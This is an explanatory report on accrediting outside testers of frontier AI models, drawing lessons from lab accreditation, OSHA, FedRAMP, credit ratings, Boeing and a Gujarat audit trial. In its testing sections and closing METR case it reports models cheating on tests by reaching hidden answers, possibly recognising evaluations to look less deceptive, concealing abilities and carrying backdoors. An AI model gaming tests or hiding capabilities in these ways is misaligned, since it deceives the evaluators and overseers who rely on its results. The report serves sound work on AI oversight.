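# Accredited third-party testing of frontier AI models before release: who may test, how testers qualify, and what a national AI standards centre could do

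## What accredited pre-release testing means

In accredited third-party testing of frontier AI models, outside bodies measure what a new model can do before the public can use it. An authority accredits these bodies by confirming beforehand that they are competent and impartial. Testing already happens unevenly, but accreditation is missing almost everywhere. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models, government institutes in the United States and Britain test some of them, and private groups test others under contract with the developers.

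A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Several laws define the category by the amount of computation used in training, usually 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Under this definition, a model stops counting as frontier as newer models overtake it, whereas a model that passes a computation threshold stays above it permanently.

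Most large developers have a safety framework, a published set of rules for measuring and limiting severe risks from their models. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 companies with one by May 2025. Testers look largely for the dangers named in these frameworks. Cyber tests check whether the model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Biological and chemical tests measure how far it could help someone make a weapon. Autonomy tests check whether it can carry out long tasks unsupervised, including ones that would let it escape its developer's control. Safeguard tests check whether the model's refusals, filters and monitoring hold up against someone trying to get round them. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, companies typically assess capabilities and mitigations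 in two separate stages. Much of the work is automated. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes tests that question a model by a repeatable method and score each answer without a human judge, often using another language model.

Developers do most of this testing themselves, and they know their models best. But they also choose the tests, decide how hard to push and pick what to publish, and they lose money if the launch is delayed. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. They also describe how close-knit teams, even when acting in good faith, talk themselves out of their doubts. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI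 Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points to selective reporting by developers who gave results only with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look safer than it will be once somebody bypasses them.

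Some evidence suggests that outside testers find problems that developers miss. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems which developers then fixed before release. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or would audit developers, so they have a stake in the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also concede that a third party with no conflict of interest may still have too little access to the model to judge it.

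### Three questions about one model

Suppose a developer is about to release a model called Heron. In its safety framework, the company promises to measure before every release how much the model helps an untrained person produce a dangerous pathogen. If the help exceeds a set level, the company will hold the release until its filters stop nearly all requests for such help and a safety committee has signed off.

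An evaluator tests what Heron can do. She gives it several hundred laboratory troubleshooting problems with the filters off and compares its answers with those of working biologists. Then she turns the filters on and tries to get past them. She might find that Heron does better than most of the biologists and that 4 of 200 attempts got through the filters. These measurements don't show whether the company kept its promises.

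A compliance audit looks for evidence that a company has kept each commitment in its framework. For example, the auditor checks whether the company ran its pathogen test on the version it is about to release, rather than an earlier one, and whether the committee saw the bad results before it signed. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning the framework into a list of specific controls and checking each against organisation charts, internal reports, staff interviews and the technical systems. Heron could be very dangerous and still pass this audit if the framework allows the release of dangerous models. A harmless model could also fail because someone missed a required meeting.

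In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the plan is good enough. The company may have set its pathogen threshold too high, "nearly all" may be too weak a promise for a model with millions of users, or the framework may leave out cyberattacks. This judgment depends on how much risk is acceptable, which can't be determined by measuring Heron.

The three jobs call for different people. James and Chase Malackowski, who have a commercial interest as founders of an AI assurance company, write in The Korea Times that the big accounting firms know how to check an organisation against stated controls but still need to add frontier-model expertise to their methods, while specialised AI laboratories have the technical depth but test models rather than do compliance work. Homewood and colleagues propose pairing the two for the more demanding reviews. Writers use "audit" differently. Homewood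 and colleagues use "review" for checks against a company's own policy and associate audits with legal duties, while Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" for both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against outside standards.

### Registration, licence, accreditation

A government that wants to control who tests Heron can use registration, licensing or accreditation. Registration puts the evaluator's name on a public list, usually without anyone checking its skill. A licence is legal permission to test, and an evaluator may not test without one. The *Glossary* of the US StandardsPortal defines accreditation as a third party's attestation that a body has formally demonstrated its competence "to carry out specific conformity assessment tasks". Because accreditation covers only specific tasks, an evaluator accredited for cyber tests would not be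 accredited for biology tests.

A legislature can use licensing, accreditation or both. It could license any evaluator that submits a form and pays a fee, make accreditation a condition of the licence, or leave accreditation voluntary and let customers decide whether it matters to them. California's scheme for independent verification organisations is one of several recent attempts to set up such a system. These organisations are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to verify AI systems or developers.

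In accreditation, a standard-setter writes the requirements for testers, and an accreditor examines a tester against them. The tester then examines the developer's product, and a buyer or regulator who could not judge the test personally relies on the accreditor's judgment of the tester. NIST (2004), the US government's standards agency, distinguished the bodies that test and certify products from the accreditors that evaluate those bodies. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Information* (2005) added a further step, recognition, in which someone checks the accreditor. The arrangement depends on the parties being independent of one another. According to The Cyber AB's *ISO 17011*, accreditors are independent of the bodies they accredit and of those bodies' customers, normally do not distribute profits, and reassess the bodies at regular intervals.

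Four international standards, published jointly by ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), hold the chain together:

- ISO/IEC 17011 governs accreditors. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17011*, from an American accreditor, lists testing, inspection and certification among the activities they may accredit.
- ISO/IEC 17025 governs testing and calibration laboratories; IEC (2017) applies it to any organisation doing laboratory work, however few its staff.
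- ISO/IEC 17020 governs inspection bodies, which examine an item, process or procedure and determine whether it meets a requirement.
- ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services, which DIN, the German standards institute, classes as third-party work.

Testing Heron looks like laboratory work under 17025. The compliance audit is closer to inspection, because ISO (2026) allows the requirements to come from a company's internal specifications, and a safety framework could serve as one. Judging adequacy does not clearly fit any of the four, because conformity assessment starts from a stated requirement, and the adequacy question is whether that requirement is right.

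Accreditation adapts slowly. ISO published a new edition of its 17020 standard on 27 March 2026, and the international accreditors' association gave inspection bodies three years to qualify under it, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* by UKAS, Britain's national accreditor. Brundage and colleagues warn, however, that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

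Standards are the weakest part of accreditation for frontier AI testing. NIST has proposed an overarching standard for AI testing but does not expect it to prescribe particular methods, because they are still changing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, has made a start by issuing best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. An accreditor could check today whether an evaluator keeps good records and manages its conflicts of interest, but would have much less basis for judging whether the evaluator's pathogen test is the right one.

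### What a tester is allowed to see

How much a competent evaluator can learn depends on what the developer gives them access to. The table lists types of access, based on those in Charnock and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues, from the shallowest view of the model to the deepest, followed by access to the company's own files and people.

| Access | What the tester can find out | What stays hidden, or what it risks |
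|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product behaves for an ordinary customer; obvious ways round its safeguards | Refusals mask the model's real ability, and usage limits can keep samples too small |
| Version with safeguards removed | What a user could get from the model after defeating its safeguards | Results still depend on the tester's skill at prompting |
| Visible reasoning | Whether a failed task was a refusal, apparent underperformance or real inability | The written reasoning may not match what drives the answer |
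| Output probabilities and further training | More exact estimates of ability; harmful behaviour that extra training brings out | Testers could work out details of the model's design |
| Weights and full internals | Dangerous abilities that questions and answers miss entirely; signs of concealment inside the network | The greatest danger of theft or reverse engineering |
| Internal records and staff | Whether the developer's own tests agree; who decided what, and on which evidence | Leaks of trade secrets; employees may censor themselves |

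Charnock and colleagues call the first three kinds of access "black-box" when the tester gets them before release, because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Developers closely guard a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which the tester can run any process on the model indirectly without holding a copy of the weights. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft EU rules covering weights, hosting infrastructure and whatever access a company gives its own employees, arguing that testing through an interface alone cannot identify some systemic risks.

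Even a limited record can be useful. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which METR, a private evaluator, received only an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation gave METR some information, though METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

Testers also need enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both 2025 models, had one week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they rely on public benchmarks and basic prompting. But during a longer testing period, the developer may change the model so much that the tested version is no longer the one it releases.

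Charnock and colleagues would accept black-box access for a minor update and reserve full internal access for step changes in capability or for cases where the release decision depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. They place the best current practice at level 1. At level 4 the auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but they think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

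### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A test can show that a model has a capability more firmly than it can show that the model lacks one. If Heron writes just one exploit for a piece of software that works when the evaluator runs it, Heron can write exploits for that software. If Heron fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found a way to draw it out.

Even a large number of failed attacks gives limited assurance. Suppose the evaluator makes 1,000 attempts to get pathogen instructions past Heron's filters and every one fails. If those attempts are independent and typical of what users will try, she can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000 (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of attempts). A million such attempts after release could still yield up to about 3,000 successes. Attackers may succeed more often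 than typical users because they search for wording that works and then share it.

More trials of the same sort would shrink that figure, but the main problem is that the range of possible inputs is far too large to cover by sampling. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box results are sensitive to the evaluator's choice of technique, and that such methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off only by a particular trigger. Users can also add software that the evaluator lacked, giving the model tools and a way to work through long tasks. Such software can raise performance considerably without changing the model, so Heron may be able to do a task in June that it failed in March.

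The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might partly reflect an ability to recognise evaluations. Testers with deeper access to a model miss less. They can train it further to bring out abilities that prompting misses, and inspecting its internals may expose concealed ones. Neither method checks everything the model could do.

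Positive findings also need care. Charnock and colleagues warn of false positives, where evaluators overestimate a danger, and a high score on laboratory questions does not show that someone could use the model to make a weapon. But others can check a disputed positive by examining the transcript and rerunning the test. A negative finding records only the attempts that failed, so the most an evaluator can honestly certify is that she did not elicit the capability with the access, methods and time she had. Accreditation can give readers grounds to trust her competence, but it cannot expand what she was able to test. Brundage and colleagues also propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

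## How other industries qualify their testers

For most products, an accreditor can check a laboratory's skill with a proficiency test, which means giving it a sample whose correct result the accreditor already knows. NIST requires proficiency testing for accreditation under the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), the US government's scheme for accrediting testing and calibration laboratories.

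### NVLAP: accrediting a laboratory step by step

According to NIST, NVLAP runs a separate accreditation programme for each field of testing, and each programme adds its own test standards and methods to the general requirements of ISO/IEC 17025. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program*, Congress can order a new programme, and a company or government agency can request one. NVLAP's chief consults interested parties about each request and decides whether the programme is needed.

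A laboratory applies by paying the fees and sending the documents that describe how it manages its work. Assessors then visit, using checklists so that every laboratory gets a comparable examination. They watch staff carry out tests, inspect the equipment, read past test reports and review the training and competence records of everyone whose work affects the results. Before leaving, they give the laboratory a written report. The laboratory has thirty days to show that it has corrected each fault or to submit a plan for doing so.

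To get and keep NVLAP accreditation, a laboratory needs accurate results as well as good paperwork. It fails proficiency testing if its results fall outside NVLAP's limits, if it skips a scheduled round, or if it cannot get acceptable results on NIST's Standard Reference Materials, whose properties NIST already knows well. NVLAP denies or suspends accreditation if the laboratory does not correct the failure.

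The first accreditation lasts one year. Assessors return during the first renewal year and every two years after that, and NVLAP may also visit unannounced. Each laboratory holds a written scope listing the tests it may advertise as accredited. NVLAP can revoke part of the scope, which makes sanctions easier to use than if it could only revoke the whole. A laboratory facing revocation has thirty days to appeal to the director of NIST, and the revocation does not take effect until the appeal is decided.

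NVLAP can also draw on scientists at its parent agency, NIST. One NIST optics researcher advised on proficiency tests for lighting, joined some site visits and co-wrote the handbook for laboratories that test energy-efficient lamps (NIST, 2010).

NIST accredits manufacturers' in-house laboratories as well as commercial, university and government ones. An AI developer's internal evaluation team could earn accreditation on the same principle, but the developer would still choose what to test and what to publish.

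### Underwriters Laboratories and OSHA

In electrical safety, testing began long before any federal system for approving testers. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* traces Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to William Henry Merrill Jr., an engineer who inspected the electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. With two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional fire insurers' organisations, he opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station and ran its first test on 24 March 1894. Unlike a manufacturer paying for its own approval, the insurers had a financial reason to want accurate results, because they would lose money if a laboratory passed a dangerous product.

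Writing in The Korea Times, the Malackowskis treat this history as a model for AI. They argue that a technology always arrives first, then a way to measure it, then a profession, and finally a market that trusts the profession's measurements. UL's later history fits this sequence less neatly. In the early 1970s the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, ruled that it would accept electrical equipment approved by a nationally recognised testing laboratory "such as, but not limited to" UL and Factory Mutual, another established laboratory. But OSHA gave other laboratories no way to show that they also qualified.

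Compliance Engineering (1995), a trade magazine, recounted what followed, largely from the point of view of MET Laboratories, a small rival in Baltimore. OSHA published a recognition procedure in 1973, then moved to revoke it after many critical comments. MET applied in 1974. The Federal Trade Commission complained twice that OSHA was shutting out competent laboratories. MET sued in 1982, and OSHA settled the following year by promising new rules. In 1984 OSHA conceded that it had "effectively established an OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly", then missed its own deadline. MET sued again, a federal judge lost patience, and OSHA finally issued the rule on 12 April 1988. OSHA recognised MET about 15 years after the laboratory first applied.

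The rule is still in force, with amendments, as *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* in the Code of Federal Regulations. A laboratory must have the equipment, trained staff, written procedures and quality controls for each type of product it wants to approve. It must inspect factories as well as samples, so that the product on sale matches the one it tested. It must also handle complaints fairly and be "completely independent" of the makers and sellers of the equipment, and of the employers who have to use it.

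OSHA staff review each application, visit the laboratory where necessary and make a recommendation. OSHA then publishes a preliminary finding, and anyone has at least 30 days to submit evidence for or against the applicant. Recognition lasts five years. Applicants pay fees that cover OSHA's full costs, so OSHA does not need a separate budget for each new laboratory. Any interested person can supply information that starts a revocation, but the laboratory can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where OSHA has to prove its case.

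Even a completely independent laboratory can have a commercial tie to manufacturers, because they hire the laboratories that certify their products, as Lab Manager notes. OSHA has also interpreted the independence requirement leniently. The 1988 rule gave UL and Factory Mutual temporary recognition for five years without the checks that applied to everyone else, and in 1993 OSHA moved to extend it indefinitely. By then UL was running programmes in which customers did some of the testing themselves. According to Compliance Engineering, OSHA's lead auditor wrote in a memo that these programmes appeared to go beyond what the rules allowed. MET sued a third time, and in February 1995 a court ordered OSHA to finish reviewing UL and Factory Mutual. A month later OSHA issued an interpretation that allowed manufacturers to carry out tests as long as an unaffiliated laboratory made the final decision.

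UL still held at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances in 1995. Its quality and reputation may partly explain this, as well as its head start. But OSHA had come to depend on UL too heavily to shut down UL's programmes, so it loosened its reading of the rule. A government that names its preferred AI evaluators in a statute before it has a procedure for admitting others could also become too dependent on them to apply its rules strictly. OSHA eventually brought UL into the ordinary process, and on 1 October 2019 it published decisions expanding the recognition of UL, MET and a third laboratory.

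This system depends on written test standards, and OSHA recognises each laboratory for a particular list of them. To qualify, a standard must normally provide an adequate level of safety and come from a standards body that consulted industry, users, experts and government. Updating the list is slow. In the 1990s MET complained that adding or changing a standard took months or even years. Lab Manager reported that OSHA proposed changes to its list in September 2025 and was removing 16 standards in 2026.

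### Cloud security assessors under FedRAMP

Software resembles AI more than household appliances do, because it changes after approval and adversaries attack it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, dates from 2011 and sets common security requirements for cloud services that US agencies buy. Under its established route, a provider hires a third-party assessment organisation to test the service against a catalogue of security controls that NIST maintains. The assessor reports its findings, and a federal agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk and use the service.

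The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation examines FedRAMP assessors against ISO/IEC 17020, the inspection standard, and FedRAMP's extra requirements. Assessors may sell security consulting, but not to a provider whose service they assess. Congress put FedRAMP into statute in 2022 and required assessors to report each year on any foreign ownership or influence.

FedRAMP separates the technical examination from the decision about acceptable risk. An assessor can report that a provider patches its servers late without ruling on whether the Treasury should store data there. For frontier AI, this would mean that an evaluator reports what a model can do and someone with public authority decides whether it may go on sale. FedRAMP had the great advantage that NIST's list of controls already existed when the programme began, so accreditors could ask whether an assessor knew how to check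 them. Even with that list, it was hard for periodic assessments to keep up with constantly changing software, and in 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, began redesigning the programme to rely more on automated evidence.

The provider still chooses and pays the assessor, an arrangement that failed badly in credit rating. Accreditation is supposed to keep the assessor honest.

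### Rating agencies that issuers chose and paid

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. From 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" to help set how much capital a brokerage had to hold, and other regulators began using ratings in their own rules. SEC staff granted this status by letter, with no formal criteria in law, until Congress created a registration system in 2006.

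In credit rating, the issuer of a security chose and paid the agency that rated it, and this arrangement failed. An issuer could take a planned mortgage security to several agencies, find out what rating each was likely to give, and pay only the one whose rating it used. Stricter agencies lost the business. Rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that they later cut to junk, and banks and pension funds had bought those securities partly because regulators treated the ratings as reliable.

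The agencies also relied on models built on data that included no nationwide fall in house prices, so biased payment was not the only cause. But there is evidence that payment mattered. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two comparisons. In one agency, the internal team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers, and the gap predicted later downgrades. In the other comparison, an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors rated the same companies, and their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

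After the reforms, issuers still chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to charge upfront for their ratings, which weakened their incentive to win business with a flattering preview. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an SEC office to examine the agencies every year, told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, and restricted the other services agencies could sell to companies they rated. The Senate had also voted for a board to assign agencies to new structured securities, but the final Act replaced this with a study. The SEC published the study in 2012 and did not set up a board.

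The Malackowskis credit the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 with creating a profession of qualified company auditors. Congress created a dedicated body to police that profession only in 2002, through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the accounting scandal at Enron. This body, a private non-profit corporation, decides who may audit public companies, investigates those auditors and sets fines. Three former SEC chairmen had also asked Congress to make companies change their auditors periodically, but Congress declined. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

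### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate aircraft certification work to private people and organisations. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing selected employees to check its designs on the FAA's behalf while they remained on Boeing's payroll. The FAA has good reason to delegate, because the people building a new aircraft usually understand it best and the agency could not hire enough engineers to repeat all their work.

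On the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated to Boeing much of the review of MCAS, new flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's readings. Boeing assumed that if the software activated wrongly, pilots would recognise and counteract the problem within seconds. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A House Transportation Committee investigation that ended in 2020 found that Boeing had not shared with the FAA a 2012 simulator result in which one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond. Boeing had also made the software considerably more powerful during development, and FAA officials did not fully understand the change.

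The failed delegation rule let the manufacturer choose its own examiners and let the regulator hand over a safety-critical review without first checking the assumptions behind it. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. Companies face penalties if their managers interfere with those employees. The FAA may not delegate the key safety findings until it has itself reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

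Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers, because the agency still needs their engineers. AI regulators face the same shortage of staff who understand the product. The MCAS case suggests that a regulator relying on a company's experts needs enough expertise of its own to know which assumptions to question.

### The Gujarat trial

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some evidence of how much better a different arrangement would work, which failures like these do not show.

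In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring many heavily polluting plants to submit a pollution audit every year. Each four-member audit team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the state pollution regulator recertified the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

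But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and nearly everyone involved thought the reports were worthless. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, roughly $200. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

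Working with the regulator, the researchers put 233 plants into a reformed system by random draw and left 240 under the old one. The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran through 2009 and 2010. The reform had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant could not replace it.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
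- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced, at the same spot in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

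The researchers scored accuracy by taking the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant and dividing it by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. This let them average the gaps for pollutants as different as smoke and sewage. A score of zero meant that the auditor had matched the back-checks, and a score of one meant that the auditor's readings were one standard deviation too high on average.

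Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. The clearest evidence that auditors had invented readings came from suspended particles, the fine solids in boiler smoke. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the surprise visits found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

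| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, about 56% of back-check readings across all pollutants met the standard, but auditors reported a share about 29 percentage points higher. The reform reduced this overstatement by 23 points, or roughly 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining cluster in the table shows.

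Some firms audited plants under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed rules. The firms' qualifications were the same under both systems, so the difference came from how they were hired, paid and checked, not from better auditors choosing the better-paid work.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This result is less secure than the one on honesty, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely moved, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters,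 which had the most to fear from the regulator. It took its harshest measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't establish how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and report as before. Without random assignment, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Without a fixed fee, randomly assigned auditors might not be paid enough to cover the cost of honest work. The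 researchers also warn that two years is short, and that back-checkers could eventually collude with auditors. A tentative estimate puts the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Administrative procedures are the easiest to transfer to AI. Site visits, surprise inspections, accreditation for a limited scope and public comment on applicants don't depend on what the laboratory tests, so an AI accreditor could adopt them immediately.

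The lesson about money also applies to frontier AI, but the Gujarat design would need changes. The researchers there could randomly match 473 plants with several dozen audit firms, whereas frontier AI has far fewer developers. An evaluator assigned to a developer this year will probably hope for work from it later. The evaluator may also need months to learn the developer's systems, so annual reassignment would waste much of what it learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. They add that reputation may discipline auditors better in a concentrated market, but that recent American experience shows it is not enough without oversight.

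In a back-check of an AI evaluation, a second team can expose an ability that the first missed, but it cannot confirm that an ability is absent. The second team can test exactly the same version of the model, whereas a plant's emissions change from day to day. In Gujarat, the colleges used the same standard procedure as the auditors, so a large and consistent gap between their results pointed to dishonesty. With AI, a gap may only mean that one team is better at prompting, and docking the other team's pay would then punish it for being less inventive.

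The largest gap between AI testing and these industries is in test methods. Fire laboratories still set furnace temperatures minute by minute using a standard curve from a 1919 fire-resistance study in which UL took part. Electrical laboratories look for shock and fire, and pollution auditors have a numerical limit for each substance. An evaluator testing Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, has no comparable limit for help with a pathogen and no agreed procedure for drawing out all of the model's knowledge. The evaluator may also miss the most important failure because nobody has thought to look for it.

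Some of the precedents also involved new or changing products. Mortgage securities had become far more complicated by the 2000s, and MCAS was new to the 737. In both cases the testers relied on assumptions that had never been seriously tested, and few outsiders could prove them wrong before the damage occurred. In Gujarat, testers with conflicts of interest failed even though the methods were simple and settled, but a second visit exposed the false readings within weeks. If an AI evaluator slants its conclusions to keep a client, a reviewer will find it much harder to tell bias from an honest disagreement about method.

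UL's early years are somewhat encouraging, because Merrill began testing long before OSHA had criteria for recognising laboratories. Governments could let AI evaluators develop methods first and accredit them against those methods later. Until then, someone has to lose money when the evaluator is wrong, as fire insurers did with UL, and so have a reason to want accurate tests. A developer that wants to launch on schedule has the opposite incentive in the short run.

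Proficiency tests might be possible sooner than full test standards. An accreditor could train a model to hide a particular ability, give the model to several evaluators and see which of them find the ability. The model would be a rough equivalent of NIST's reference materials, since the accreditor would know the correct answer in advance. Passing such a test would be weaker evidence of competence than it is in chemistry, where a laboratory that measures lead correctly in a reference sample will probably measure it correctly in a customer's similar sample. A planted ability may be easier to find than one that emerged in training, and the test would need to be replaced often as models and the methods for probing them change.

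## Private evaluators working without accreditation

No authority currently accredits the private groups that test frontier models. Developers decide which groups to invite and what to show them, and some contracts also let developers decide what the testers may publish.

Developers can choose from only a handful of testing groups, most of them small nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, SecureBio tests for biological dangers, and Irregular runs cyber tests.

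### What the contracts allow

The Frontier Model Forum says its member companies use outside assessment "where appropriate", to confirm a safety claim, bring in an independent method or add expertise. The company therefore decides whether to invite an outside assessor. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one developer's approach.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team tests an early version of the model using its own methods. In a methodology review, outsiders examine an experiment that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, which it released with open weights. Its staff had deliberately trained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and few outside groups had the infrastructure to repeat that work. The reviewers recommended changes over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some and published its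 reasons for rejecting others. OpenAI also asks specialists to try their own scenarios on a version that refuses nothing, and to score how much it would help a novice. Only the independent evaluation lets outsiders both gather the evidence and draw the conclusion.

OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, in money or in subsidised use of its models, and says payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline, but they still have an incentive to please the developer because they need to be invited back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new laws on AI auditors, described what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

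OpenAI has also published excerpts from its contracts. Under these terms, an unreleased model's outputs, the evaluator's work on them and the terms of the contract are all confidential, and the evaluator needs written approval to publish any of it. If an evaluator under a contract like this found that Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier sections, gives real help with a pathogen, she could tell the developer but could not warn the public before release without the developer's consent. But in one excerpt, researchers may publish results they get from the publicly released version, and most confidential information other than trade secrets loses its protection after two years.

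OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors have published their own reports after such a review. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the outside testers it had worked with. It said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. The contract excerpts do not specify how many days a tester gets.

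### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not produce a figure that it trusted. METR times software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours.

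According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without the usual guardrails, and access to the model's raw written reasoning. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks it exploited flaws in the test environment to reach hidden tests or expected answers. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

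| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle estimate, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks, and METR had no data for several of them once it left out the cheating attempts.

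If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate a model that found a shortcut but could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with engineering work it never did. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so an equally careful tester with different instructions might get a different result.

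Even so, METR said it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that the model had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is reasonable, but the scores came from OpenAI, whose model was being tested, and relying on the trend means assuming that this model followed it.

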